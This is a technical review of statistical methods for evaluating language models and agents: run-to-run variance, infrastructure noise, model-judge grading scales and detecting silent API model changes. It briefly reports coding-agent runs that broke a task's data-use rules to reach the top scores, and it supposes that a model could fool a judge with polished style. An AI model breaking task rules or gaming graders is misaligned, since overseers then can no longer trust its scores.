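For paired comparisons on small samples, none of the non-Bayesian intervals that Bowyer and colleagues tried had the right coverage. Their Bayesian replacement assigns each model an unknown accuracy and allows the models' successes to be correlated, with a prior that favours positive correlations. It then draws 10,000 random combinations of these values and weights each by how well it fits the data. The simulated data came from the same assumptions as the Bayesian method, which gives it an advantage. When they changed the distribution of true accuracies, however, it generally still did at least as well as the Gaussian interval.

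These methods correct the error rate but don't add power. With 20 questions, a valid interval is 27 points wide. The Gaussian interval is least reliable for probabilities near zero, which matter most in safety testing.

### Scores from whole runs

A coding agent may take dozens of steps to solve one task, and developers usually publish only the percentage of tasks solved in one run of the benchmark. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much that percentage varies. They tested three models with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results) at two temperatures each. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

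The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent would differ by 3 points or more about 16% of the time (own calculation). Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. In one case, two such runs produced the same first 93 tokens (word fragments) and then phrased a thought slightly differently. One then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

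Bjarnason and colleagues then applied the Gaussian plan with runs in place of questions. For two agents with the same standard deviation σ between runs, the number of runs per agent is

2 × 7.85 σ²/δ².

With σ at 1.5 points, an evaluator needs 9 runs of each agent to detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect 1 point.

The plan assumes that run scores are roughly Gaussian. In the paper's own check, 11 of the 12 groups of ten runs passed the Shapiro–Wilk test, but the paper notes that the test has little power with ten runs. It would detect Laplace noise only about 15% of the time (own estimate). If every group had Laplace noise, the chance of at least 11 passes would still be about 44%, compared with 88% if every group were Gaussian (own calculations), so the result is weak evidence that the noise is Gaussian.

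Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of σ, even when the noise is exactly Gaussian. An observed standard deviation of 1.5 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from 1.0 to 2.7, so the plan for detecting 2 points could be anything from 5 to 30 runs per agent. The apparent differences between configurations may be mostly chance. If all of them had a true value of 1.4 points, 95% of ten-run estimates would fall between 0.8 and 2.0, which is nearly the whole range observed. (These are own calculations.)

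### What averaging does to the shape

Each run score averages many right-or-wrong results, which is a better reason than the Shapiro–Wilk results to expect nearly Gaussian scores. Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3, so it is zero for a Gaussian. For one right-or-wrong result with p = 0.5 it is −2, the lowest possible value. Averaging n independent results divides it by n, so for 500 questions it is −2/500 = −0.004. No realistic number of runs would be enough to detect such a small departure.

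Nor could anyone exploit it. For a symmetric distribution close to a Gaussian, the standardised Fisher information J is about 1 plus a sixth of the squared excess kurtosis. Here that is 1.000003, so the best conceivable test on run scores would save about three runs in a million. (This treats the score as continuous, since the formula for a location shift gives meaningless results for discrete values.)

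Averaging the results of a run loses no efficiency for accuracy, because single answers had none to spare, but it can lose a lot for continuous scores. If the differences on single tasks follow a Laplace distribution, J is 2 and the best test needs half the data. Averages of 500 such differences have a J of about 1.000006 (own calculation). An evaluator who keeps only the run averages can't recover this advantage later, so any method that uses the shape of the noise has to work on the individual results.

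Scores from repeated runs on a single task aren't averaged this way. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored each delivered program by AUC, the chance that it ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one. They ran six agent–model pairings 52 times each. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the full spread of the pairings' averages, 0.0095. The scores also had a distinct upper tail. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on data use, including the seven with the highest scores. Excluding these ten lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695. The extreme values here mostly had an identifiable cause, so the researchers learned more by checking the programs than they could have from a robust test.

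### What the spread between runs leaves out

Wang objects to measuring noise only by the spread between runs, as Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, does for its confidence intervals. The objection applies equally to the plan of Bjarnason and colleagues, because repeated runs on the same tasks show only prediction noise. Their calculation of 36 runs is therefore for detecting a 1-point difference on those 500 tasks, not on other tasks of the same kind.

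If data noise between the two agents is a sixth of the prediction noise from one run each, the smallest general difference that 36 runs per agent can detect is 1.4 points. If data noise is half the prediction noise, the smallest is 3.1 points, and unlimited runs would lower it only to 3.0 (own calculations from Wang's ratios, with σ = 1.5).

The spread is also a poor estimator of prediction noise. With five runs of 100 questions, it reduces 500 results to five averages and estimates a variance from those. The alternative is to estimate the variance of the answers to each question, average those variances and divide by the number of questions. When every answer has a 50% chance of being right, Wang finds that the variance of the first estimate is about 500 times that of the second. The typical error is 71% of the true value for the first and 3% for the second (own calculation).

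Published task results often allow the better estimate. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 16 scenarios, each with a neutral and an irritable simulated user. The agent passed the automated checks every time on 15 of the 32 combinations, failed every time on one and had mixed results on the other 16. Based on the number of passes on each combination, the standard deviation of the pass rate between runs should be about 6.3 points (own calculation). The benchmark's overall quality index varied by only 0.94 points, partly because it averages the pass rate with five grades from a language model.

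### Failures that hit many tasks at once

The question-by-question estimate and the near-Gaussian shape both depend on the tasks in a run succeeding or failing independently, but a network outage or an overloaded server can make many tasks fail together.

Suppose an agent normally solves 60% of tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. In one run out of 20, an outage makes a tenth of the tasks fail, which lowers the score by 6 points. The standard deviation rises to 2.0 points, and the plan for detecting a 2-point difference from 9 runs per agent to 16. The excess kurtosis is now about 2.8 instead of nearly zero. A benchmark with ten times as many tasks would reduce the ordinary noise to 0.5 points, but the outages would keep the total at 1.4. And 60% of ten-run samples would contain no outage at all, so neither the estimated σ nor a Shapiro–Wilk test would give any warning.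 (All figures for this example are own calculations.)

Infrastructure failures are common. They account for roughly 27% of the original attempts in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of Terminal-Bench results. Liu and colleagues needed 768 scored runs to compare eight agents, and another 341 runs ended in service failures, cancellations or runtime errors. Evaluators usually rerun such attempts instead of scoring them as zero. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) reports adopting this rule after 30 attempts that ended in connection errors had been counted as failures. In another incident, the robot's vision service went offline, the agent correctly reported this, and the grader marked it wrong.

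Rerunning an agent biases the results if the decision to rerun depends on its score, so Liu and colleagues used only completion time and status to choose which runs to count. It can also be hard to tell whether the agent or the test setup caused a failure, but excluding every crash would favour agents that use resources carelessly. Liu and colleagues counted running out of memory as the agent's failure. *Benchmarks as Software* likewise keeps attempts that ran out of time, although 11.8% of them had completed the task.

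Despite Wang's objection, the spread between runs can still help detect shared failures. It includes whatever affects a whole run, while the question-by-question estimate assumes independence, so a spread well above the estimate is a sign of such failures. For the 12 configurations of Bjarnason and colleagues, Wang's Beta model predicts an average standard deviation of 1.39 points, and the observed average is 1.37 (own calculations, averaging the variances). This agreement is better evidence for independent outcomes, and so for a nearly Gaussian shape, than the Shapiro–Wilk tests. The check is weak for a single agent. With ten runs, the observed variance must be about 1.9 times the predicted variance to be significantly higher, and the true ratio in the outage example is only 1.8.

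Other benchmarks do show excess variation. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found that a model that allows more variation than independent coin tosses fits results much better on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and on Toolathlon, a test of agents. Standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty, although the rankings hardly changed. Shared failures could cause the excess variation, but so could agents that are unexpectedly good at particular tasks.

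Some faults affect every run equally, so they don't show up in the spread of scores between runs. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for memory and processing power. Between the strictest setting and no limit, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% of tasks and the score rose by 6 points. The errors explain only part of the rise. Tripling the allowance removed most of them without significantly changing the score, because most of the affected tasks would have failed anyway. Above that level, extra memory let the agent use methods that were impossible before. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

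Anthropic therefore advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the settings are known to match. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used the same approach to recalibrate version 4.0. This version allows eight hours for every task and has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

Kimi K2.6 came last in the *AgentLens* ranking with a quality index of 28.1, well below the next lowest at 45.1. Podivilov and colleagues read the records of individual attempts and traced the result mainly to a fault at the hosting company that garbled the model's tool calls. If the fault was present throughout, repeated runs would have produced similarly low scores, and the small spread would have made the result look reliable.

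## Grades on a short scale

When a question has no single right answer, a person or another language model, known as a model judge, often grades the response, typically from 1 to 5. Grades contain more detail than right-or-wrong marks, so a statistical test designed for them might need less data. But the theory of location shifts gives an absurd answer when applied to grades.

### Why a grade cannot shift

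Suppose every grade is a whole number and a new version of a model raises each grade by 0.02. A grade of 4 becomes 4.02, which no grader gives, so a single answer proves that the model has changed. Noise that takes only a few exact values therefore has infinite Fisher information for a location shift.

Duan and colleagues (2011) analyze how to detect a signal in noise that takes only the values −σ and +σ. A signal weaker than σ can't change the sign of a reading, so the sign shows which value the noise took. Subtracting that value leaves exactly the signal. The detector is simple to build but requires knowing σ.

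Real grades can't move like this, because a slightly better model still gets grades of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and only their frequencies change. An evaluator may miss the problem because software that estimates a density usually smooths it, which makes the information finite. If the grades have a standard deviation of 1.1 and the software blurs each one by 0.1, the standardised Fisher information J is about 120 (own calculation), but that number depends almost entirely on the blur.

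### Why very large information can be useless

Even when the noise does shift, a very large Fisher information may not help with a realistic sample. *Finite-Sample Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Location* (Gupta, Price and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples, both based on a Gaussian with standard deviation 1.

The first adds a rare spike, an exact value far from the centre that occurs with a small probability ε. The spike makes the information infinite. With many more than 1/ε observations, the spike value appears repeatedly and its position gives the shift exactly, but with far fewer it probably never appears. If ε is 0.001, 61% of samples of 500 contain no spike value (own calculation). The usual estimator, maximum likelihood, then does worse than the plain average. It picks the shift that makes the data most probable, and because the density at the spike is infinite, that shift lines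 the spike up with some ordinary observation.

The second example adds fine sawtooth ripples to the middle of the Gaussian. The ripples hardly change the density but make its slope steep, and Fisher information depends on the slope. With ripples of slope 10 and width 0.001 between −1 and 1, the information rises from 1 to about 600 (own calculation). An evaluator can use the ripples only after locating the shift to within one ripple, because moving the curve by a whole number of ripples lines them up again. The Gaussian part gives that precision only after about a million observations (1/0.001²). With far fewer observations, no method does better than it would on a plain Gaussian.

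Gupta and colleagues replace the ordinary Fisher information with the smoothed Fisher information I_r, which is the Fisher information after adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation r to each observation. It can't exceed 1/r². Added noise much wider than the ripples removes them and brings I_r back to about 1. For the spike with ε = 0.001, I_r is about 1.1 when r is 0.1 and about 11 when r is 0.01 (own calculation).

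Their main theorem covers any known noise shape. If r is a suitable small fraction of the distribution's interquartile range (the width of its middle half), then with probability at least 1 − η the error of the smoothed estimate is at most about

√(2 ln(1/η)/(n I_r)).

This is roughly how far a Gaussian with variance 1/(nI_r) strays from its centre with probability η. A second theorem shows that, for noise already smoothed in this way, no method can do appreciably better. The results are tight only when n is large and η is small. *High-dimensional Location Estimation via Norm Concentration for Subgamma Vectors* (Gupta, Lee and Price, 2023) extended the first theorem to ordinary failure probabilities, with r shrinking as n^(−1/8). At that rate, ten times as much data reduces r by only a quarter (own calculation).

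In the 2022 paper's experiments, the noise was Laplace with a narrow spike containing 0.1% of the probability. With 500 observations, the unsmoothed estimate was very accurate when the sample included the spike and erratic otherwise. Smoothing with a blur of 0.05 made the estimate better than all the alternatives tested, including the average. With 3,000 observations, the unsmoothed estimate usually found the spike and was far more accurate than the average. The smoothed estimate was typically less accurate than the unsmoothed one but had fewer large errors.

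Smoothing also gives a sensible sample size in the earlier example, where J was 40,000 and the formula gave a fiftieth of a question. Smoothing the differences by one point, the size of the shift, reduces J to about 100 and raises the sample size to 8 questions (own calculation). This number is cautious, since a single difference would nearly always reveal the shift.

Smoothing does not solve the problem for grades. Every grade is one of a few exact values, so I_r stays large for any narrow blur, and the evaluator needs a different model of the change.

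### Information in grade frequencies

Let p_k be the probability of grade k, and suppose a change of size θ turns it into p_k + θh_k. The numbers h_k describe the direction of the change and add up to zero, because what one grade loses another gains. (They have nothing to do with the h in δ = h/√n.) The log-probability of grade k then changes at the rate h_k/p_k. This rate averages zero over the grades, and its variance is the Fisher information:

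I = Σ h_k²/p_k.

The locally optimal detector adds up h_k/p_k over all the answers. The mean grade, by comparison, has efficacy (Σ k h_k)²/Var(grade).

Suppose the five grades have probabilities 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25, which gives a mean of 3.7 and a variance of 1.21. A new version of the model raises some answers from a 1 to a 2, so h = (−1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The information is 1/0.05 + 1/0.10 = 30, while the mean grade has an efficacy of 1/1.21 = 0.83. The best test is therefore about 36 times as efficient. It scores each 1 as −20, each 2 as +10 and every other grade as 0. The mean is less efficient because most of its variance comes from differences other than the one between 1s and 2s.

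The table shows how many answers each test needs when 2% of answers change grade, assuming the old frequencies are known from long experience. If the evaluator has to estimate them from a separate sample of equal size, both samples need twice as many answers. (All figures for this example are own calculations from large-sample formulas.)

| Change | Information | Answers, best test | Answers, mean grade |
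|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 30 | 655 | 23,743 |
| From 2 to 3 | 15 | 1,309 | 23,743 |
| From 3 to 4 | 7.5 | 2,617 | 23,743 |
| From 4 to 5 | 6.5 | 3,019 | 23,743 |
| From 1 to 5 | 24 | 818 | 1,484 |

Each row has a different best test, so the evaluator has to specify the direction before seeing the data. A test designed for moves from 1 to 2 has no power against moves from 4 to 5, and choosing the direction that best fits the results produces too many false positives. An evaluator without a prediction can use the chi-squared test, which compares the frequencies of all five grades at once. It needs about 995 answers to detect the change from 1 to 2, still far fewer than a test of the mean needs. But it responds to any change in the frequencies, including one that leaves the answers no better on average.

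Counting the grades of 1 is simpler and takes 933 answers here, but splitting the scale between 3 and 4 would miss the change completely. Medical statisticians see the same pattern in trials that rate patients' outcomes on a scale. *Model-Assisted Bayesian Estimators of Transparent Population Level Summary Measures for Ordinal Outcomes* (2025) found in simulations that reducing the outcome to two categories usually reduced power considerably, and tended to leave enough power only when the split fell where the treatment had its largest effect.

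For some changes the mean grade is the best statistic. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the many-facet Rasch model, in which

log(P(k)/P(k − 1)) = ability − difficulty − severity − τ_k.

Here ability is a property of the model under test, difficulty of the question and severity of the judge, and the thresholds τ_k need not be evenly spaced. A small rise in ability makes h_k proportional to p_k times (k − mean), so the locally optimal detector adds up the grades (own calculation). According to the paper, treating grades as evenly spaced numbers can reverse the apparent direction of an effect, and more data won't correct this. This can happen when, for example, two models' grades differ in spread as well as level. When the same judges grade the same questions and only ability changes, using the mean grade loses no power to detect a small change.

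### What coarse grading loses

Grades often stand for a quality that varies continuously. Suppose quality has a Gaussian distribution, the grader reports only which of a few ranges an answer's quality falls into, and a better model shifts the distribution up. The evaluator must then replace the optimal nonlinearity with its average within each range. Cabral Farias and Brossier (2013), in *Optimal Scalar Quantization for Parameter Estimation*, show that the information lost equals the mean squared difference between the nonlinearity and these averages.

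For Gaussian noise the nonlinearity is a straight line, so the share of information lost is the squared error from replacing each value with the average of its range, divided by the variance. Max (1960) calculated the smallest possible squared error in *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, a study of how to digitise signals. The table shows the share of information kept, which is 1 minus this error when the variance is 1, and the number of answers needed to detect a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation (own calculations).

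| Number of grades | Information kept, at most | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.637 | 1,233 |
| 3 | 0.810 | 970 |
| 4 | 0.883 | 890 |
| 5 | 0.920 | 854 |
| Continuous | 1 | 785 |

So a third grade helps much more than a fifth. These values require the best cut-offs, which for five grades put about 11% of answers in each of the end grades and 30% in the middle one. The lopsided frequencies of the earlier example still keep 89% of the information, and the mean grade uses nearly all of it, 87% of the original. The 36-fold advantage of a specialised test has vanished because the improvement is now spread over the whole scale. With only two grades, the position of the cut-off matters more. A pass mark that 95% of answers reach keeps just 22%. (These are own calculations.)

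The loss can be smaller for other noise shapes. According to the figures in Cabral Farias and Brossier, two grades split at the centre keep 81% of the information for Cauchy noise and all of it for Laplace noise, for which the sign test was already the best test.

Pass-or-fail grading can also hide a change completely. *Scattering Measures and Information Geometry* (2026) points out that a single cut-off at the centre keeps no information about a small symmetric change in spread. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, studies a similar problem in judges that grade several criteria at once. If every hidden score moves away from the pass mark in proportion to its distance from that mark, no verdict changes. Under a Gaussian model, a third grade reveals this stretching. Cole fitted the model to one judge's grades on two sets of mathematics and science problems and stretched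 one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5. With 1,024 answers and three grades, a test given both distributions detected the stretch at least 96.5% of the time.

These stretches were artificial, and the model did not fit grades on a third benchmark of health questions. Extra grades would also not expose every problem. If an AI model learns a polished style that a judge mistakes for competence on every criterion, its grades can look exactly like those of a better model.

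### How model judges use the scale

The calculations so far assume that the grader uses the whole scale, but many model judges don't. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded Thai bar-exam essays on a scale with half points. All 15 grades it gave in the cross-grading phase were either 3.5 or 7.5, although its written justifications were coherent. A judge that uses only two grades is in effect marking pass or fail, even if the prompt describes a finer scale. A Llama judge in *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) gave nearly every answer an 8, while workers in the relevant occupations used much more of the scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which covers research-level mathematics, Qwen judges gave mostly grades near 10 out of 10, but GPT-OSS judges spread theirs widely.

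Other judges avoid the ends of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) tested three models on a clinical scale from 0 to 5, and all gave too few 0s and 5s and too many 1s and 4s. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 12 judges with human graders on Brazilian exam essays marked out of 1,000. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. The judges also differed in severity, from 30 points above the human graders to 189 below.

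Some of this compression may come from errors in the human grades. Essays with the highest human grades include some that the rater overrated, and a second rater will tend to grade those lower. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) checked this by comparing human raters with each other. For each additional point in one rater's grade, the other's grade rose by 0.44 to 0.54 points, depending on the trait. For each additional point in the official grade, the judges' grades rose by 0.14 to 0.54 points. The official grade is less noisy because it combines two ratings, so if the judges were as good as the raters, their grades should have risen by more than the raters' did. They didn't, so the judges do compress the scale.

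Compressing grades reduces power only if the noise shrinks less than the differences between answers. If a judge halves both the differences and the noise, the evaluator needs the same number of answers as before. If it halves only the differences, the evaluator needs four times as many (own calculation). Either way, a gain of 0.1 in a judge's grades may correspond to a larger gain in human grades.

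Researchers have not agreed on a best scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that LLM judges agreed most closely with people on a scale from 0 to 5 and least closely on one from 0 to 10. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tested five scales on 30 combinations of dataset and judge, and each scale performed best at least once. Evaluators would benefit from trying several scales on a sample of the answers they want graded.

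### Averaging the judge's grade probabilities

A model judge assigns a probability to each possible grade before it prints one. Evaluators usually keep only the most likely grade. If one answer gets a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, and another gets a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4, both receive a 4, although their expected grades (the averages weighted by probability) are 4.4 and 3.6. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of detail as a main source of inconsistent judgments.

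*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods on pairs of responses where people had marked the better one. The expected grade was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When Llama-3.1-8B graded each response separately on a nine-point scale, without first writing an explanation, using the expected grade raised accuracy on one benchmark from 72.2% to 79.3%. Much of the improvement came from breaking ties. The most likely grades were equal for 35% of pairs, and on those pairs the expected grade favoured the better response 69% of the time. *JudgeMoE* also found the expected grade better in most cases.

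Using the expected grade should also help detect small changes, though these studies measured only agreement with people. If a judge draws its grade at random from its probabilities, the draw adds to the prediction noise. The expected grade avoids this extra noise. For GPT-4o without an explanation, the grade probabilities had an average standard deviation of about a tenth of the scale, or 0.4 grades on a scale from 1 to 5. If the paired differences have a variance of 1.21, removing the random draws would reduce the number of questions needed for the same power by roughly 28% (own calculation).

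The saving depends on whether the judge writes an explanation before grading. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o do this, the standard deviation fell to about 0.16 grades, which would make the saving only about 4% (own calculation). By the time the model gives a grade, its explanation has usually determined which one. The remaining uncertainty comes from which explanation the model happened to write, and an evaluator can average over that only by running the judge several times.

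### When added noise helps

A judge that always reports its most likely grade can also miss small improvements. Suppose it rounds an underlying score to the nearest grade. An improvement from 3.8 to 4.0 then has no effect, because both round to 4. If random noise enters before the rounding, the 3.8 answer will get a 3 more often than the 4.0 answer, and the average over many gradings will show the difference. Engineers call the deliberate addition of such noise dithering. The general effect, in which noise improves a nonlinear system, is called stochastic resonance.

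*Information and Statistical Efficiency When Quantizing Noisy DC Values* (2018) calculates the Fisher information of a constant that an instrument measures in Gaussian noise and then rounds. With little noise, the information is large near a rounding threshold and almost zero midway between two. For a value midway between two thresholds and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 grades, it is about 0.0015 per grading. Adding enough noise to bring the total to 0.3 raises it to 4.6, some 3,000 times as much. The unrounded value would have given 100. (These are own calculations.)

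Duan and colleagues (2012) study the same effect in a detector that in effect has a three-grade scale, with an output of −1 below a lower threshold, 0 between the thresholds and +1 above the upper one. In Gaussian noise, its efficacy peaks when the noise's standard deviation is about 0.6 times the distance from the centre to either threshold (own calculation). If the existing noise is weaker than that, adding more improves detection, but the detector never does as well as an average of the unrounded readings.

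Added noise can't improve a locally optimal detector in the limit of weak signals and large samples. Duan and colleagues prove that the sum of two independent noises has no more Fisher information than either one. As with coarse grading, the evaluator no longer knows the original reading, so the best nonlinearity is the average of the old one over all the readings that could have produced the new value. This averaging reduces the nonlinearity's mean square, which is the Fisher information.

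An evaluator therefore has little reason to add noise to a judge's scores before they are rounded to grades (dithering). If the grade probabilities are available, the expected grade avoids most of the rounding. In a benchmark with many questions, the answers already vary in quality, so a small improvement moves some of those near a threshold into the next grade. Dithering is useful mainly when the same few answers keep recurring and the judge returns only a whole grade.

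Gupta and colleagues' smoothing method made their estimate more accurate by adding noise, but it is not an exception, because their sample of 500 observations was too small for the large-sample limit to apply. The unsmoothed estimator relied on a spike, and the sample usually contained no observations from it.

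## Detecting a silent change in a model behind an API

Most developers use language models through an API, a service that receives a prompt and returns text. The company running the service can change the model without telling anyone, perhaps by swapping in a compressed version to save money. It can also change the model by accident. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone found them, even though at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

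A user who reruns a benchmark every hour to catch such changes needs hundreds or thousands of questions each time to detect a small change in accuracy. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) instead use Fisher information to find prompts whose answers shift visibly after even a tiny change to the model.

### The power of the best test

Suppose the user sends one prompt n times and records only the first token of each answer. Let p_k be the probability that this token is token k. The provider then changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by a small amount ε. Chauvin and colleagues prove that the power of the best test with false-positive rate α approaches

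Q(Q⁻¹(α) − ε√(n × SNR²)), where SNR² = vᵀJᵀ I(p) J v.

This is the earlier power formula for a location shift, with SNR² (the squared signal-to-noise ratio) in place of I. It too relies on local asymptotic normality, with ε shrinking as 1/√n. The symbols in SNR² have the following meanings:

- v is the direction of the change. It lists how much each parameter moves relative to the others, scaled to length 1.
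- J is the Jacobian, a table of slopes. It gives the rate at which each token's probability rises or falls as each parameter increases, so Jv lists the rates d_k at which the token probabilities respond to this particular change.
- I(p) is the Fisher information of the token distribution. It combines those rates into Σ d_k²/p_k, the same formula as for grade frequencies.

The theorem assumes the tester knows the token probabilities before and after the change. A real user knows neither set of probabilities, so the formula gives an upper limit on the user's power.

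### Tied tokens and temperature

The user can't see the parameters or choose how the provider changes them, but can choose the prompt and usually the temperature. A language model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, z_k, and picks token k with a probability proportional to exp(z_k/τ), where τ is the temperature. With this rule, SNR² simplifies to

SNR² = Var(w)/τ²,

where w_k is the rate at which the change moves logit k, and the variance is over tokens drawn with probabilities p_k. (This restates the paper's matrix formula.) A change that raises every logit equally has no effect. A change to the logit of a token that the model almost never picks has almost none.

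Suppose only two tokens have a real chance, and the logit of the first exceeds that of the second by a gap g. The model picks the first with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−g/τ)), and each answer provides

p(1 − p)/τ²

of Fisher information about g. The table gives its value for three gaps (own calculations, as are the other figures for this example).

| Gap g | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.01 |
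|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 25 | 100 | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 19.7 | 42 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.02 | almost 0 |

Lowering the temperature magnifies any difference between the logits, which is why the formula divides by τ². But it also makes the model pick the leading token more consistently, which shrinks p(1 − p). If the tokens are exactly tied, p stays at 0.5 and the information grows as 1/τ². If one token leads by a logit gap g, p(1 − p) eventually shrinks exponentially, faster than 1/τ² grows, so the information peaks at a temperature of about g/2.4 and falls toward zero below it.

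To detect a change of 0.01 in the gap with the usual 80% power, a user needs about 314,000 answers at τ = 1 if the tokens are tied, and slightly more if the gap is 0.5. At τ = 0.05, the user needs 785 answers if the tokens are tied and 4.3 million if the gap is 0.5.

Chauvin and colleagues prove the same result for any number of tokens and call it a phase transition. As the temperature approaches zero, SNR² goes to zero if a single token has the highest logit, and to infinity if two or more tokens tie for it. The infinite limit requires that the change move the tied logits by different amounts, which is true of almost every direction of change. Chauvin and colleagues call prompts with tied top tokens "border inputs".

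At zero temperature, the small-shift theory no longer applies, because any change in the gap is large compared with τ. A model that used to alternate between two tokens will now always give the same one. This resembles the earlier example of uniform noise, where a single value beyond the edge proved that the distribution had moved.

Chauvin and colleagues found many exact ties, which should never occur if logits can take any value. They attribute the ties to the limited precision with which computers store numbers and to small variations between identical requests.

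### Finding and watching border inputs

Their method, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), has two stages. In the first, the user sends many very short prompts, three times each, at the lowest available temperature. Any prompt that produces different first tokens counts as a border input. If a prompt has two equally likely first tokens, three tries reveal this 75% of the time. A fourth try is worthwhile only if more than three quarters of the candidates are border inputs. The user then sends each border input another 50 times to record how often each token appears.

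In the second stage, the user repeats the border inputs at regular intervals and compares the answers with the record. The simplest rule is to report a change whenever a token appears in one set of answers but not the other. This rule almost never misses a model that has settled on one of two tokens, but it needs more than a few answers per input to avoid false alarms. On an input with two equally likely tokens, an unchanged model gives the same token three times in a row 25% of the time. With five such inputs and three answers to each, the rule would give a false alarm in 76% of checks (own calculation).

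Chauvin and colleagues therefore used a graded measure in their experiments, the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new token frequencies, averaged over the prompts. For a prompt with two equally likely tokens, three identical answers give a distance of 0.5 and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. If each of the five prompts gives three identical answers, the average is 0.5, which an unchanged model reaches only about once in 1,000 checks (own calculations). Someone checking every hour would still get about nine false alarms a year, so it makes sense to wait for a change to persist.

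Using several prompts also improves detection for the same cost. Five prompts with ten answers each did better than one prompt with 50 answers.

### Results on altered models and live services

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduced TinyChange, a collection of slightly altered models for comparing detection methods. Each variant is an open model that has been trained for a few more steps, had some of its parameters deleted, or had random noise added to them. The B3IT experiments used nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, between 105 and 1,182 of 20,000 short prompts were border inputs.

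The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a changed model scores higher on the detection measure than an unchanged one, which is 0.5 for guessing. B3IT reached 0.90 with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best earlier method that also sees only text reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 for $67. B3IT still reached 0.87 on models given a single step of further training on one example. These averages combine obvious changes with some that are nearly undetectable, and they don't give the false-positive rate at any particular threshold.

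Chauvin and colleagues also searched for border inputs on 131 live endpoints, each a model offered by a particular provider, covering 78 models and 34 providers. Using up to 2,000 prompts, they found at least one border input on 102 endpoints (78%) and at least five on 91. They searched only endpoints that cost at most $0.50 per million tokens on average.

The method did not work on the other 29 endpoints. Two of these hid the model's reasoning, so the first token never appeared in the response. Some reasoning models that did have border inputs cost more to check because they had to write many tokens before producing any visible output. Whether a model has border inputs also depends on the provider. In an earlier search, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had dozens on Anthropic's own service and none on Amazon's.

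For the monitoring trial, the researchers chose 53 endpoints from that earlier search and checked them daily for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints qualified. The provider Together AI had announced one of the changes in its public log, which said that requests for one Mistral model were being redirected to a different, larger one. Nobody has confirmed the other seven, and the trial could not show how many changes the method missed. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

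### What log-probabilities add

Some services return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. The 2025 method sends the single letter "x" ten times, averages each token's log-probability, and compares the averages with earlier ones. A permutation test repeatedly reshuffles the old and new readings to estimate how large a difference would arise by chance. On a smaller version of TinyChange with five models, this method had an AUC of 0.915 and would cost $0.14 a year. Comparing the models' accuracy on 100 algebra questions from MMLU gave an AUC of 0.878 and would cost $332.

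B3IT comes close to this method because the answer to a border input, where the top two tokens are nearly tied, keeps much of the information in the log-probabilities. Suppose the gap between the top two logits varies between requests as a Gaussian with standard deviation s, and the service always returns the leading token, so the token shows only the sign of the gap. If the average gap is zero, the token keeps 64% of the information in a direct reading of the gap, the same as the best two-grade scale. If the average gap is 3s, it keeps only 1.5% (own calculation). Users therefore have to search for ties unless they can see log-probabilities, in which case almost any prompt works.

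However, few services provide log-probabilities. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues received them from 23% of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Providers can also block such cheap checks. During the study, OpenAI introduced a 16-token minimum for output from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter.

The researchers tracked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. They asked four providers about some of these. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details.

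### Other tests that see only text

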